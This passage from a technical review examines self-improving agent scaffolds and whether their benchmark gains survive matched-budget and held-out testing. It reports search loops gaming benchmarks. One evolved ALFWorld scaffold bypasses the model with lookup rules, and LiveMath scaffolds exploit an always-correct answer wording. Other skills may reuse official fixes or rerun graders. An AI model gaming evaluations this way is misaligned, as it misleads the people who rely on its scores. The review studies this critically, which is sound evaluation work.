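DGM and HGM, the two Gödel machines from the previous section, had used results on the 60 Pro tasks as feedback. ELITE came within two tasks of both systems without using any results from those tasks. On the other two benchmarks, every ELITE run beat every DGM and HGM run. An ELITE search took 4.9 hours, compared with 43.2 for DGM and 15.7 for HGM, though the systems ran different numbers of jobs in parallel.

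With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE raised the Pro score from 33.3% to 45.6%, averaged over three runs. DGM and HGM scored higher, at 50.0% and 48.3%, but in single runs. ELITE was ahead on the other two benchmarks, with 56.7% on Verified and 61.3% on Polyglot.

The Pro gain is surprisingly large, since ELITE had no information about which Pro tasks the agent failed. Later tests of one search suggest why. Six of the seven versions from the first successful round scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, although each made a different change to an agent that scored 60.0%. The starting scaffold probably had weaknesses that many sensible edits could remove, or its own score was unusually low. The seventh version's edit lowered the score to 3.3%.

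The average edit in the formula above accounted for most of the gain. A variant that made a single edit per round, with no comparison or merging, still reached 81.7% on Pro. But it left the Verified and Polyglot scores at 64.0%, so exploring and merging several edits may be more useful for other kinds of tasks. This variant and the ones that follow were each run only once.

When the agent version was chosen by having the model compare the seven versions in pairs, it scored 85.0% on Pro but only 46.0% on Polyglot, 18 points below the starting agent. The comparisons apparently failed to detect serious damage. Choosing the version with the best score on 30 Pro tasks gave 91.7% on Pro, six points above ELITE, but ELITE did better on the other benchmarks. An external score evidently still helps with the kind of task it measures.

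ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, so a weak starting point doesn't explain all of its gains. With Claude Opus 5.5, scores rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. These results come from a single search, but they are harder to attribute to fixing a crude editor.

### Choosing by the model's own preference

Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO) chooses between versions of a scaffold using the agent's preferences among its own attempts. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) notes that this approach is attractive because language models often agree with people when they compare two outputs. Any single comparison can be wrong, so RHO averages comparisons over several tasks. Unlike the task-by-task method of Lee and colleagues, it produces a scaffold for future tasks.

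Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, describe a single round:

1. A model rates the difficulty of past tasks, and a sampling rule picks ten that are both hard and unlike one another.
2. The agent attempts each one three times. It looks for mistakes within each attempt and for disagreements between attempts, such as different plans or answers.
3. It uses these findings to write three candidate scaffolds and attempts the ten tasks with each.
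4. It compares each new attempt with one made under the old scaffold. The candidate with the highest average preference replaces the old scaffold if that average is above zero.

Pan and colleagues tested RHO on OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5. Held-out pass rates rose from 59% to 78% on SWE-bench Pro, from 71% to 76% on Terminal-Bench 2, and from 29% to 37% on GAIA-2, which tests office-style work in a simulated environment. Three methods that store notes or memories without using correct answers reached at most 64%, 73% and 32% on the same benchmarks. Pan and colleagues also report 62% on SWE-bench Pro for Meta-Harness, which had access to a score but was limited to one round instead of its usual 20 or so. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how Meta-Harness would perform with its normal budget.

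A second team, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), has since repeated the method in *HarnessPro*. They obtained 80% on SWE-bench Pro with the same model and agent, and raised GLM-5.2 with Claude Code from 56% to 75%. The gains on Terminal-Bench were again smaller, at four of 59 tasks for GPT-5.5 and two for GLM-5.2. Two results with GPT-5.5 are too few to estimate reliably how much scores vary between runs, but the 20-point gain on SWE-bench Pro doesn't seem to have been luck.

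The cause is less clear. One skill that RHO generated for SWE-bench Pro is an instruction to reuse a proven fix from history. This can be good practice, but the history available to the agent might contain the official solution if it includes later versions of the repository. Other additions, such as tracing the code before editing and running targeted tests, are clearly useful in ordinary work.

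### Tests that the model writes itself

Like RHO, *HarnessPro* hides correct answers and official tests from the search, but it replaces RHO's preferences with tests that a model writes after reading each task and one attempt at it. These tests stay fixed for the whole search. In a preliminary check, they caught 83.3% of the failures, while models that judged attempts directly caught 41.7%. If 60% of attempts were right and each method accepted 90% of those, about 89% of the accepted attempts would be right with the tests, compared with about 70% with direct judgement.

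With GPT-5.5, the performance-first version of HarnessPro passed 80.8% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 76.3% for RHO, and cost a third less per task. On SWE-bench Pro the two were almost equal, at 80.7% and 80.0%. Removing the written tests lowered the pass rates to 74.6% and 72.0%. The reported standard deviations, 1.0 and 0.6 points, come from testing the finished scaffolds three times, so they don't measure how much results would vary between separate searches.

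Running a test gives real evidence of what a program does, but the model still decides what the program should do. If the model misreads the task, its tests can reject a correct program or approve a wrong one. *Verify by Doing* (2026) applies the same idea within a single task. It checks, for example, the state of an application after the agent has acted, and it resets the scaffold before the next task.

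### Does a score return by another route?

SelfSearch comes closest to working without outside feedback, because it uses no benchmark tasks during the search and reports both final agents instead of only the better one. It still learns from error messages and from tests of its own edits. This feedback shows whether a tool works on code, which is also what the benchmarks require, so the method may help much less with agents that don't code. Yang and colleagues also refined the search instructions after reading traces from pilot runs, though they didn't test the pilot agents on benchmarks. SelfSearch does show improvement without task scores, but the improvement is modest and uncertain.

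ELITE is better evidence because its gains are larger and hold up across three searches, but it depends on checks that people wrote. A fixed program checks that each version compiles, loads and keeps the required interfaces, and it also runs short tests of the merged agent. These pass-or-fail checks don't measure whether an agent solves tasks better, but without them the average scores fell to 59.4% on Pro, 51.3% on Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, all below the starting agent's. The loop can therefore run without task results, but it still needs some external feedback. Scores may also have influenced the design, since seven versions per round had the best average of the four numbers tested.

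RHO has no correct answers, but the model creates a score by comparing about 60 attempts at real tasks. The traces of those attempts include whatever the software returned, and one skill RHO wrote for Terminal-Bench includes an instruction to rerun the grader, so some tasks evidently came with a way to check the work. HarnessPro runs tests, which brings it closer to using an ordinary external score. These two systems are evidence that an agent can improve from unlabelled work when its environment returns informative results, but not that a model's preferences would be enough when the environment returns nothing to check.

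## How much of the gain survives a fair comparison?

A score can rise during a search without the scaffold getting better. Each round gives the agent another try at the tasks, and it can solve more of them in several tries than in one. If the search and the final evaluation use the same tasks, the scaffold can also become tuned to those tasks. Both problems could affect the Terminal-Bench results for Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering.

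### The same number of attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested for both problems. It compared four methods on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with up to five attempts per task. All four started from the same scaffold, whose only tool is the command shell.

- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts with the starting scaffold and submits one of them.
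- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the starting scaffold, but gives the model a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
- **Scaffold evolution** attempts every task once per round, then edits a single scaffold that all the tasks share. The loop is the one from Agentic Harness Engineering, without the agent that looks up published designs.
- **Per-task evolution** edits a separate scaffold for each task after each attempt.

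In one condition, no method had access to the unit tests. For parallel sampling, the model chose among its own samples, and the other methods used their latest attempt or scaffold. In the other, the official tests supplied feedback and determined which attempt or scaffold to keep. The table gives average scores in per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, over two runs.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
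|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task evolution | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, scaffold evolution was the only method that finished below the starting scaffold. The drop came from GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, while the other two models gained a little. Parallel sampling raised all three models' scores, by 3.5 to 4.8 points. The evolution loop simply kept its latest scaffold, whereas RHO and ELITE, which improved without task results, first compared or merged several candidates.

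The 82.0% pass@1 score for parallel sampling with tests reflects five attempts per task. The official tests chose which attempt to submit, so a task counted as solved if any of the five passed, which is why the two columns match. Evolution's 69.7% is a single-attempt score. The last column is a fairer comparison because, for every method, it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. On that measure, evolution and parallel sampling were almost level when run with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at about 86% on average. Evolution fell behind only with GPT-5.4 mini, at 64.6% compared with 74.1%.

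For the two stronger models, five rounds of evolution solved about as many tasks as five ordinary attempts. If the edits had made the scaffold much better, the models' single-attempt scores should have risen clearly too, but they rose by only 3.1 and 2.7 points. Gains that small are weak evidence of improvement, because GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt scores with the starting scaffold differed by 2.5 points between the two conditions (59.4% and 56.9%), even though the setup should have been the same in both.

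Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a budget of ten attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, the model where evolution had done best. With tests, parallel sampling solved 88.7% of tasks, and evolution solved 86.5% in at least one of its ten attempts. Per-task evolution reached 94.4% and sequential refinement 93.1%, but the gap was within the variation between runs. These figures leave out the resources used to edit the scaffold, an omission that favours evolution.

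### Tasks that the search didn't use

To test for tuning, Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for the final test. The search could use the unit tests for its 45 tasks. On the 34 held-out tasks, the average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

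In the run with a budget of ten, Claude Opus 4.6's single-attempt score rose from 68.5% to 73.6% when the search and the evaluation used the same tasks, but fell from 63.3% to 63.0% when they used different tasks.

With only 34 test tasks, a true gain of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. Choosing a scaffold on ten validation tasks was also crude, since each task was worth ten points. The result rules out a large general improvement from this loop on this benchmark, but not a small one.

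The edits were mostly sensible. The shared scaffold gained rules about producing output early, reminders of how many turns remained, and checks before finishing, similar to mechanisms that other searches have found. Per-task evolution often added facts about the particular task to the scaffold. For a task that involved building a compiler, the scaffold specified version 8.16.1 of a required program. For one that involved counting tokens in a dataset, it recorded the dataset's columns and the correct way to count.

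A competent agent can often rediscover such facts within a single attempt, so recording them saves time but doesn't make many more tasks solvable. Wang and colleagues found that a set of hard tasks stayed unsolved whatever the scaffold contained. They suggest that these tasks depend on the model's reasoning, and that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the others.

### What sampling can't replace

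Scaffold evolution arguably has one advantage over sampling, which is that its result can be reused. Once a search has produced a scaffold, the agent needs only one attempt per task and no tests, whereas reaching the 82.0% above requires running the official tests on every attempt.

Over enough tasks, reusing a scaffold also takes fewer attempts than repeated sampling. Five rounds of search on 45 search tasks and 10 validation tasks take 275 attempts, while sampling five times instead of once adds four attempts to every future task. If the scaffold found by the search worked as well with one attempt per task as sampling does with five, the search would save attempts overall after about 69 tasks.

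The objection about tests only partly holds, because parallel sampling still gained 4.1 points when the model had to pick the best attempt without tests, though at five times the cost per task. The objection about reuse is stronger, but it depends on the search finding a scaffold that does better on new tasks, which it didn't do in this experiment.

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds on 48 travel-planning tasks and tested them on 72 others. The average score rose from 0.164 to 0.297 for the small model Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.323 to 0.442 for Qwen3.5-9B. Much of the smaller model's gain came from submitting usable plans more often, on 90% of held-out tasks after the search compared with 55% before. Testing on held-out tasks addresses the objection that the scaffolds were tuned to the test tasks, but Tian and colleagues didn't compare their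 loop with sampling at the same budget, so the gain could still come from extra attempts.

Two results on reusing scaffolds are less direct. Lin and colleagues moved their finished scaffold to models from three other families without further search and gained 5.1 to 10.1 points, but they tested it on the same 89 tasks that had guided the search. *DarwinX* (2026) reports that a scaffold evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified without modification, 3.4 points more than a reference version.

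### Games with more to learn

Wang and colleagues also looked for tasks on which evolution should help, and identified long games as such tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games played on a grid of coloured cells. The agent receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many moves it needs compared with people.

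The starting point was VISTA, an existing scaffold for such games, with its memory switched off. Sequential refinement kept this scaffold fixed, while per-task evolution let the agent write notes, skills, tools and event-triggered rules as it played. Each game allowed 2,000 moves. The table gives the average score over 25 games.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
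| Agent can edit its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can edit the whole scaffold | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The gains of about 80% were spread across many games. With Claude Opus 4.8, the fully editable scaffold beat the fixed one in 19 of the 25 games and did worse in four.

In one game, the agent had to match small symbols, and tools helped because GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols' size. When the agent could edit only its memory, it recorded long lists of failed combinations and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could edit the whole scaffold, it wrote a program that read the pixels exactly and compared symbols after rotation and reflection. It then cleared all six levels in 256 moves.

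However, the budget counts only moves in the game, not reasoning or tool runs. The two models ran their own tools an average of 132 and 197 times per game, so the comparison matches the number of moves but not the amount of computation.

A second set of games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, has a stricter limit. Each method had 12 hours, including any time spent editing the scaffold. The agent writes a program that plays a game such as *NetHack* or runs a simulated theme park, and it can submit versions for scoring as it works. Per-task evolution raised the average best score over five games from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. These gains are smaller, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with evolution on two of the five games.

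Wang and colleagues point to three differences from Terminal-Bench: the games leave more room for improvement, are unfamiliar enough that the agent has to adapt, and give detailed feedback at every stage. The room for improvement depends on the model as well as the game. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5.0, and the study deliberately used models that were neither close to perfect nor failing completely.

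These games also differ in purpose. The agent is supposed to learn from the task it is scored on, so tuning to that task is legitimate. The results are good evidence that an agent benefits from rebuilding its tools during a long, unfamiliar job, but they don't show that the finished scaffold would help with another game.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

A matched-budget comparison shows whether evolution beats sampling, but not how much of a particular gain came from each source. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by building two extra versions of the scaffold. Let $H_0$ be the starting scaffold, $\hat{H}$ the evolved one and S the score on the search tasks.

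The first extra version, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$, is the starting scaffold with about as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved scaffold calls the model ten times as often, the starting scaffold might get ten runs per task and a majority vote. The second, $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$, is the evolved scaffold with any detected benchmark-specific tricks switched off. The three parts of the gain are then

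$$O = S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})$$

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$

$$G = S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

O is the part of the gain due to overfitting, which here means exploiting a pattern in the benchmark. T is the part that test-time scaling can reproduce, and G is the remainder. The three add up to the whole gain because the intermediate scores cancel. An AI agent prepares both versions, and a person reviews how it matched the computation and which tricks it removed.

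In one case, Meta-Harness evolved a scaffold for the small model Qwen3-4B on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The score rose by 27.1 points, which is 13 tasks. The analysis splits the gain as follows:

1. The evolved scaffold made 1.44 times as many model calls. Ding and colleagues therefore gave the starting scaffold three attempts per task instead of two, counting any success. This accounts for 23% of the gain, or three tasks.
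2. The evolved scaffold warned the agent to trim any patch that added 12 or more lines or removed 8 or more, because successful patches in the search set had been short. Switching off this rule removed another 23%, again three tasks.
3. The other 54%, or seven tasks, came from changes such as telling the agent when an editing command hadn't altered any file.

The example also shows how much judgement the method needs. Short patches are often good, so a reviewer could reasonably call the size rule useful advice. Ding and colleagues count it as overfitting because the thresholds came from this benchmark and could discourage a valid longer fix elsewhere. They test whether the total gain is statistically significant, but a part of it that amounts to three tasks could easily be due to chance.

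They applied the method to 25 combinations of benchmark, model and search system, using Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and Agentic Harness Engineering. In the 21 with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% on average and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves about 32%. Averages worked out separately for each benchmark from their results are very different:

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
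|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (varied creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The headline figure of 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because 13 of the 21 combinations come from the two benchmarks that were easiest to exploit. On CREATE, which rewards large sets of varied answers, the searches mostly increased the number of model calls, and one evolved scaffold made 20 calls per question.

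### Shortcuts that pass a held-out test

The most extreme case of overfitting came from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent does tasks such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Claude Opus 4.8 evolved a scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The code grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every search task, but it no longer called the model. Instead, it looked up each object's likely locations in a 47-object table and followed fixed rules, such as using the microwave whenever the task mentioned heating.

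This program also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, which included types of task that the search hadn't used. That score no longer measures what Qwen can do in a better scaffold, even though the program would easily pass an ordinary held-out test. The simulation follows the same rules in every split, and Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 already knew this well-known benchmark from its training. The program would still suit anyone who only needed to solve ALFWorld.

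LiveMath contained a simpler shortcut. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option stated that another answer was right but that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was correct every time. Meta-Harness wrote code that detected this wording and chose the option without calling the model. SkillOpt made the option the default answer in its skill document, and Agentic Harness Engineering added a prompt instruction favouring it.

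The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is again always correct. With the scaffold that Meta-Harness evolved for Qwen3.5-0.8B, accuracy was 100% on those 53 questions and 31% on the other 71, or about 60% overall. SkillOpt used the same split of this benchmark, so part of its reported gain there may come from the shortcut.

Held-out tests do reveal many other failures. Outside ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on test tasks than on search tasks in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as large in eight. In four, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original.

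Choosing the scaffold by its validation score instead of its search score helped somewhat. In 16 experiments with Meta-Harness, it raised the held-out score in ten and lowered it in six. The average improvement was 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the validation questions contain the same shortcut. Methods such as *TransHarness* (2026), covered in the next section, try to limit overfitting during the search.

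The remainder G may also overstate general improvement, because some tricks may be too subtle to detect or too entangled with other code to switch off. Ding and colleagues therefore treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on general improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, the analysis assigned the whole gain to G for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, but both models did worse with their optimised scaffolds than with their starting ones on held-out tasks. The gains were only four and six of 48 search tasks, and the search had picked each scaffold for its top score. Any luck in that choice counts towards G when the analysis finds no tricks or extra computation.

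### The luck in the best score

The effect of this luck has a mathematical limit, which Tian and colleagues apply to scaffold search. Suppose a search measures K scaffolds once each. The reading for scaffold k is its true average score plus noise:

$$X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k$$

The noise has mean zero and standard deviation s. The search keeps the scaffold with the highest reading, and that reading overstates its true score by whatever its noise happened to be. This can't be more than the largest of the K noise terms, so it is enough to find a limit for their expected maximum. If the noise is normally distributed, then for any positive number λ

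$$e^{\lambda \mathbb{E}[\max_k \varepsilon_k]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_k \varepsilon_k}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \varepsilon_k}\big] = K e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The second holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. The last uses a standard formula for the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

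$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \varepsilon_k\big] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when λ is $\sqrt{2 \ln K}/s$, and the expected bias is therefore at most

$$s\sqrt{2 \ln K}$$

In the travel-planning experiments, the score from one run over the 48 search tasks had a standard deviation of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The longest search on Qwen3.5-4B tried 26 candidates. With one run per candidate, noise alone would raise the best score by at most 0.023 × √(2 ln 26) on average, or about 0.06. This is as large as many of the gains in this field. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the standard deviation and lowers the limit to about 0.03.

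The actual bias is usually smaller than the limit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the limit is loose when there are few candidates. For four equally good candidates with independent noise, the formula gives 1.67s and the true value is 1.03s. For 26, the true value is about 2s, or 0.045 in this example. If one scaffold is much better than the rest, it will probably win without luck, and the bias will be close to zero.

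Tian and colleagues checked for the bias by scoring each accepted scaffold again. In three rounds of the Qwen3.5-4B search, the winning candidates scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the loop selected them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when scored again. They report only the new scores as progress.

The second measurement also protects the search from lucky results. In an earlier run, later candidates had to beat one such result, and the loop rejected eight in a row.

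Measuring again on the same tasks removes only the luck that varies from run to run. A scaffold may also suit those tasks by accident, and then it will score well on them every time. Hu and Tang measured the combined effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classification and arithmetic. They fixed the main experiment's design in advance and compared each loop's own score with its accuracy on 600 separate questions. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high when it selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it selected on 256.

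GEPA's validation scores also overstated its gains. When GEPA was given 16 validation questions on classifying bank customers' requests, its score rose by 18.8 points on those questions but by only 1.2 on separate ones. On a second classification task, the gain was 38.8 points on the validation questions and 19.2 on separate ones. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures are no reason to doubt them.

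Hu and Tang tested stricter rules for accepting edits: requiring statistical significance, confirming each winner on a second set of questions, and adjusting for how often edits had helped in a pilot run. Over whole runs, none of these rules reliably beat keeping any candidate that scored higher. Requiring significance blocked some bad edits but also good ones, and on one task it lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement.

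Measuring the final result separately is more useful. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose freezing a shortlist of candidates after the search and collecting a separate pool of tasks. They repeatedly split the pool in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted choice, then average the results. The average estimates how well the shortlist and selection rule will do on new tasks, with a margin of error.

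Hu and Tang tested a simpler check, which scores the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection. The check removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. They estimate that detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred fresh questions, several times the number of tasks in Terminal-Bench.

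## Do improved scaffolds carry over to new tasks, other models and further rounds?

The held-out test in the previous section, where evolution left the average score unchanged, drew all its tasks from Terminal-Bench. A scaffold in regular use faces bigger changes, because users bring different kinds of task, newer models replace the one inside it, and developers rerun the search when new failures appear.

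### Keeping the changes general

Three systems from September and November 2026 search for a scaffold on one set of tasks, then test it on a different benchmark. For *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had annotators build 2,000 source tasks from public material such as GitHub repositories and Linux documentation. The team used the benchmarks only to decide what kinds of task to include, and removed any task that closely resembled a benchmark task. Each search used 120 of these tasks. *TransHarness* attempts 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro three times each, producing 300 traces to learn from. For *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) search on one benchmark in each of three fields (terminal work, legal work and engineering design) and test on other benchmarks.

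Separate source tasks reveal overfitting but don't prevent it, so each system also restricts the search. RRSI stands for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement. Regularisation is the machine-learning term for limiting how freely a model can fit its training data, and RRSI applies the idea to edits. In round t of a search with T rounds, a candidate may contain at most

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\pi t / T)\big)$$

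separate edits, rounded to a whole number. With a maximum of five and a minimum of one, the limit is five at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. Early rounds can therefore try several coordinated changes, while later rounds show more clearly which edit moved the score.

Before RRSI tests a candidate, a second model reads the code changes and rejects any that mention particular tasks, names or answers. Because this check comes first, a candidate that exploits the benchmark never gets the high score that would make it likely to be selected in later rounds. A candidate must also score no lower than the best result so far, minus an allowance for noise, and it can use many more tokens only if its gain is large enough. If a component hasn't raised the score for a set number of rounds, the system lists it for deletion.

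ModularRSI divides the scaffold into five modules: the main loop, tool use, handling of new output, management of older context, and detection of finished work. Five separate searches start from the same scaffold, and each may edit only one module. The proposer compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and prioritises the ten changes supported by evidence from the most tasks. A final round merges the five modules and removes duplicated or conflicting behaviour.

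TransHarness adds short interventions to the existing scaffold. Each has a trigger and guidance that the model sees when the trigger fires. The guidance covers what to re-examine and leaves the correction to the model. One draft instruction was to run the existing tests before finishing and fix any failures. A reviewing model found a case where the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone, so the final instruction is to fix only failures caused by the agent's own change and report the rest.

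The system then replays each trigger on recorded attempts at other tasks. It drops an intervention if its trigger fires on almost every attempt, or fires more often on successful attempts than on failed ones. A separate check rejects guidance that depends on the source task's solution.

### Gains on other benchmarks

The table gives scores in per cent before and after the search. RRSI used Claude Opus 4.8 as the executor, and the others used two versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash model.

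| System | Source tasks | Test benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRSI | Terminal work | SWE-bench Verified | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| RRSI | Legal work | Average of three office benchmarks | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| ModularRSI | Terminal work | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| ModularRSI | Terminal work | SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| ModularRSI | Code repositories | SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 76.4 |
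| ModularRSI | Code repositories | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| TransHarness | Code repositories | DeepSWE v1.1 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| TransHarness | Code repositories | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9 | 95.5 |

Every score rose, but most of these gains are too small to be certain on their own. The 95% confidence intervals for the two TransHarness gains, −2.4 to 8.8 points and −1.1 to 12.4, both include zero. The full set of tests is better evidence, because *TransHarness* reports gains of 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of three models, two kinds of scaffold and two benchmarks. Chance would rarely produce 12 gains out of 12, even allowing for the tasks the tests share.

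Language models grade the office work in RRSI's tests, so the optimisation could have tuned the scaffold to a writing style that graders like. The gain was 4.3 points on Frontier-Eng, an engineering benchmark graded by simulators instead.

Xia and colleagues also ran the legal search without their restrictions. The score on the source tasks rose from 89.4% to 92.8%, but the office average rose only from 39.7% to 40.3%, and the scaffold used 3.8 million tokens per task. With the restrictions, the source score rose only to 90.5%, but the office average rose to 43.6% and the scaffold used 2.4 million tokens per task.

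The evidence for editing one module at a time is less clear. The original scaffold in Wu and colleagues' study scored 47.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Accuracy fell to 44.2% when the search edited all five modules together, and to 46.4% when it freely rewrote the whole scaffold. Shah and Kathrotia cite this as confirmation that editing everything at once does harm. With three attempts at each of 89 tasks, however, the drops are nine and three attempts out of 267. The agent mainly became less consistent. Both versions solved more tasks at least once than the original did, but the share solved on all three attempts fell from 30.3% to 24.7%. The gains from editing modules separately also overlapped, as those from the components in *Agentic Harness Engineering* did. They add up to 11.6 points, but the merged scaffold gained 4.9.

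Each team ran its rivals' methods itself and found that its own did best. The rivals' results vary a good deal between papers. Meta-Harness gained 0.9 points on RRSI's office benchmarks and 1.9 in ModularRSI's comparison, but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE in *TransHarness*. RRSI gained only 0.3 points on DeepSWE, and that score comes from a candidate that RRSI's own acceptance rule rejected. No candidate passed the rule, so anyone following it would have kept the original scaffold.

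The meta agents in *Hyperagents* also carried over to an unfamiliar field. They transferred a way of making improvements, but still had to build a scaffold for the new task.

### Tasks recovered and tasks broken

A small net change can combine large gains and large losses. The break-even calculation for self-critique applies to scaffolds too. On DeepSWE the original scaffold solved 73.2% of tasks, so an edit raises that rate only if the share of successes it breaks is less than about 0.37 times the share of failures it recovers. The table from *TransHarness* gives the gains and losses separately, in percentage points of all attempts.

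| Method | Recovered | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness recovered about 47% of the failed tasks but broke 23% of the successful ones. TransHarness recovered almost the same share and broke 13%. Its advantage over Meta-Harness and Self-Harness comes almost entirely from breaking fewer successful tasks, while about half of its advantage over RRSI comes from recovering more failed ones.

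Part of each figure is due to chance, because a second run of the unchanged scaffold would also solve some tasks that the first run missed and miss some that it solved. The values in the recovered column are so similar across the four methods that this variation may account for much of them. These chance gains and losses cancel on average, so the net change is more reliable.

In further tests, showing the same guidance at the first opportunity, instead of when its trigger fired, lowered the score from 76.4% to 72.6%, because it recovered about as many tasks but broke more. Replacing the guidance with a fixed correction cut the score to 65.5%, well below the original scaffold. Scaffolds that learned from 25 or 50 source tasks scored 69.9% and 70.8%, and only those that learned from 75 or 100 beat the original. The 50-task version recovered 14.7 points, more than the 100-task version, but lost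 17.1 on tasks it broke. Differences of two or three points could be luck here, but the pattern is a reason for caution about searches that learn from a few dozen tasks.

### Who writes good changes, and who benefits?

A better scaffold requires a proposer that can write a useful change and an executor that can use it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. They tested seven models as proposers and six of them as executors on SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (which tests external tool use) and SkillsBench (which tests the use of skill documents). The agent worked through the tasks in batches, and the proposer revised the scaffold after each batch. They scored each task only with the scaffold that existed before the proposer saw the trace from that task.

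Each proposer's score was the average gain of three fixed executors. The best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and no model was consistently ahead. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench Verified, with an average gain of 8.2 points, and last on MCP-Atlas, with 0.6. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points against 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one SkillsBench task, the agent did not filter for events that mark a job as finished. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each wrote a skill with the same sequence of steps, and the agent solved the task with either skill.

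Executors differed much more. The table gives each model's starting pass rate in per cent, with its best gain from three proposers in brackets.

| Executor | SWE-bench Verified | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 (+4.4) | 0.0 (+5.8) | 3.6 (+1.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 (+19.3) | 4.7 (+1.1) | 25.0 (+4.3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 (+15.8) | 0.0 (+7.0) | 28.0 (+7.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 (+2.4) | 5.8 (+15.1) | 42.4 (+3.6) |
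| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 (+2.8) | 24.4 (+3.5) | 54.0 (+3.2) |
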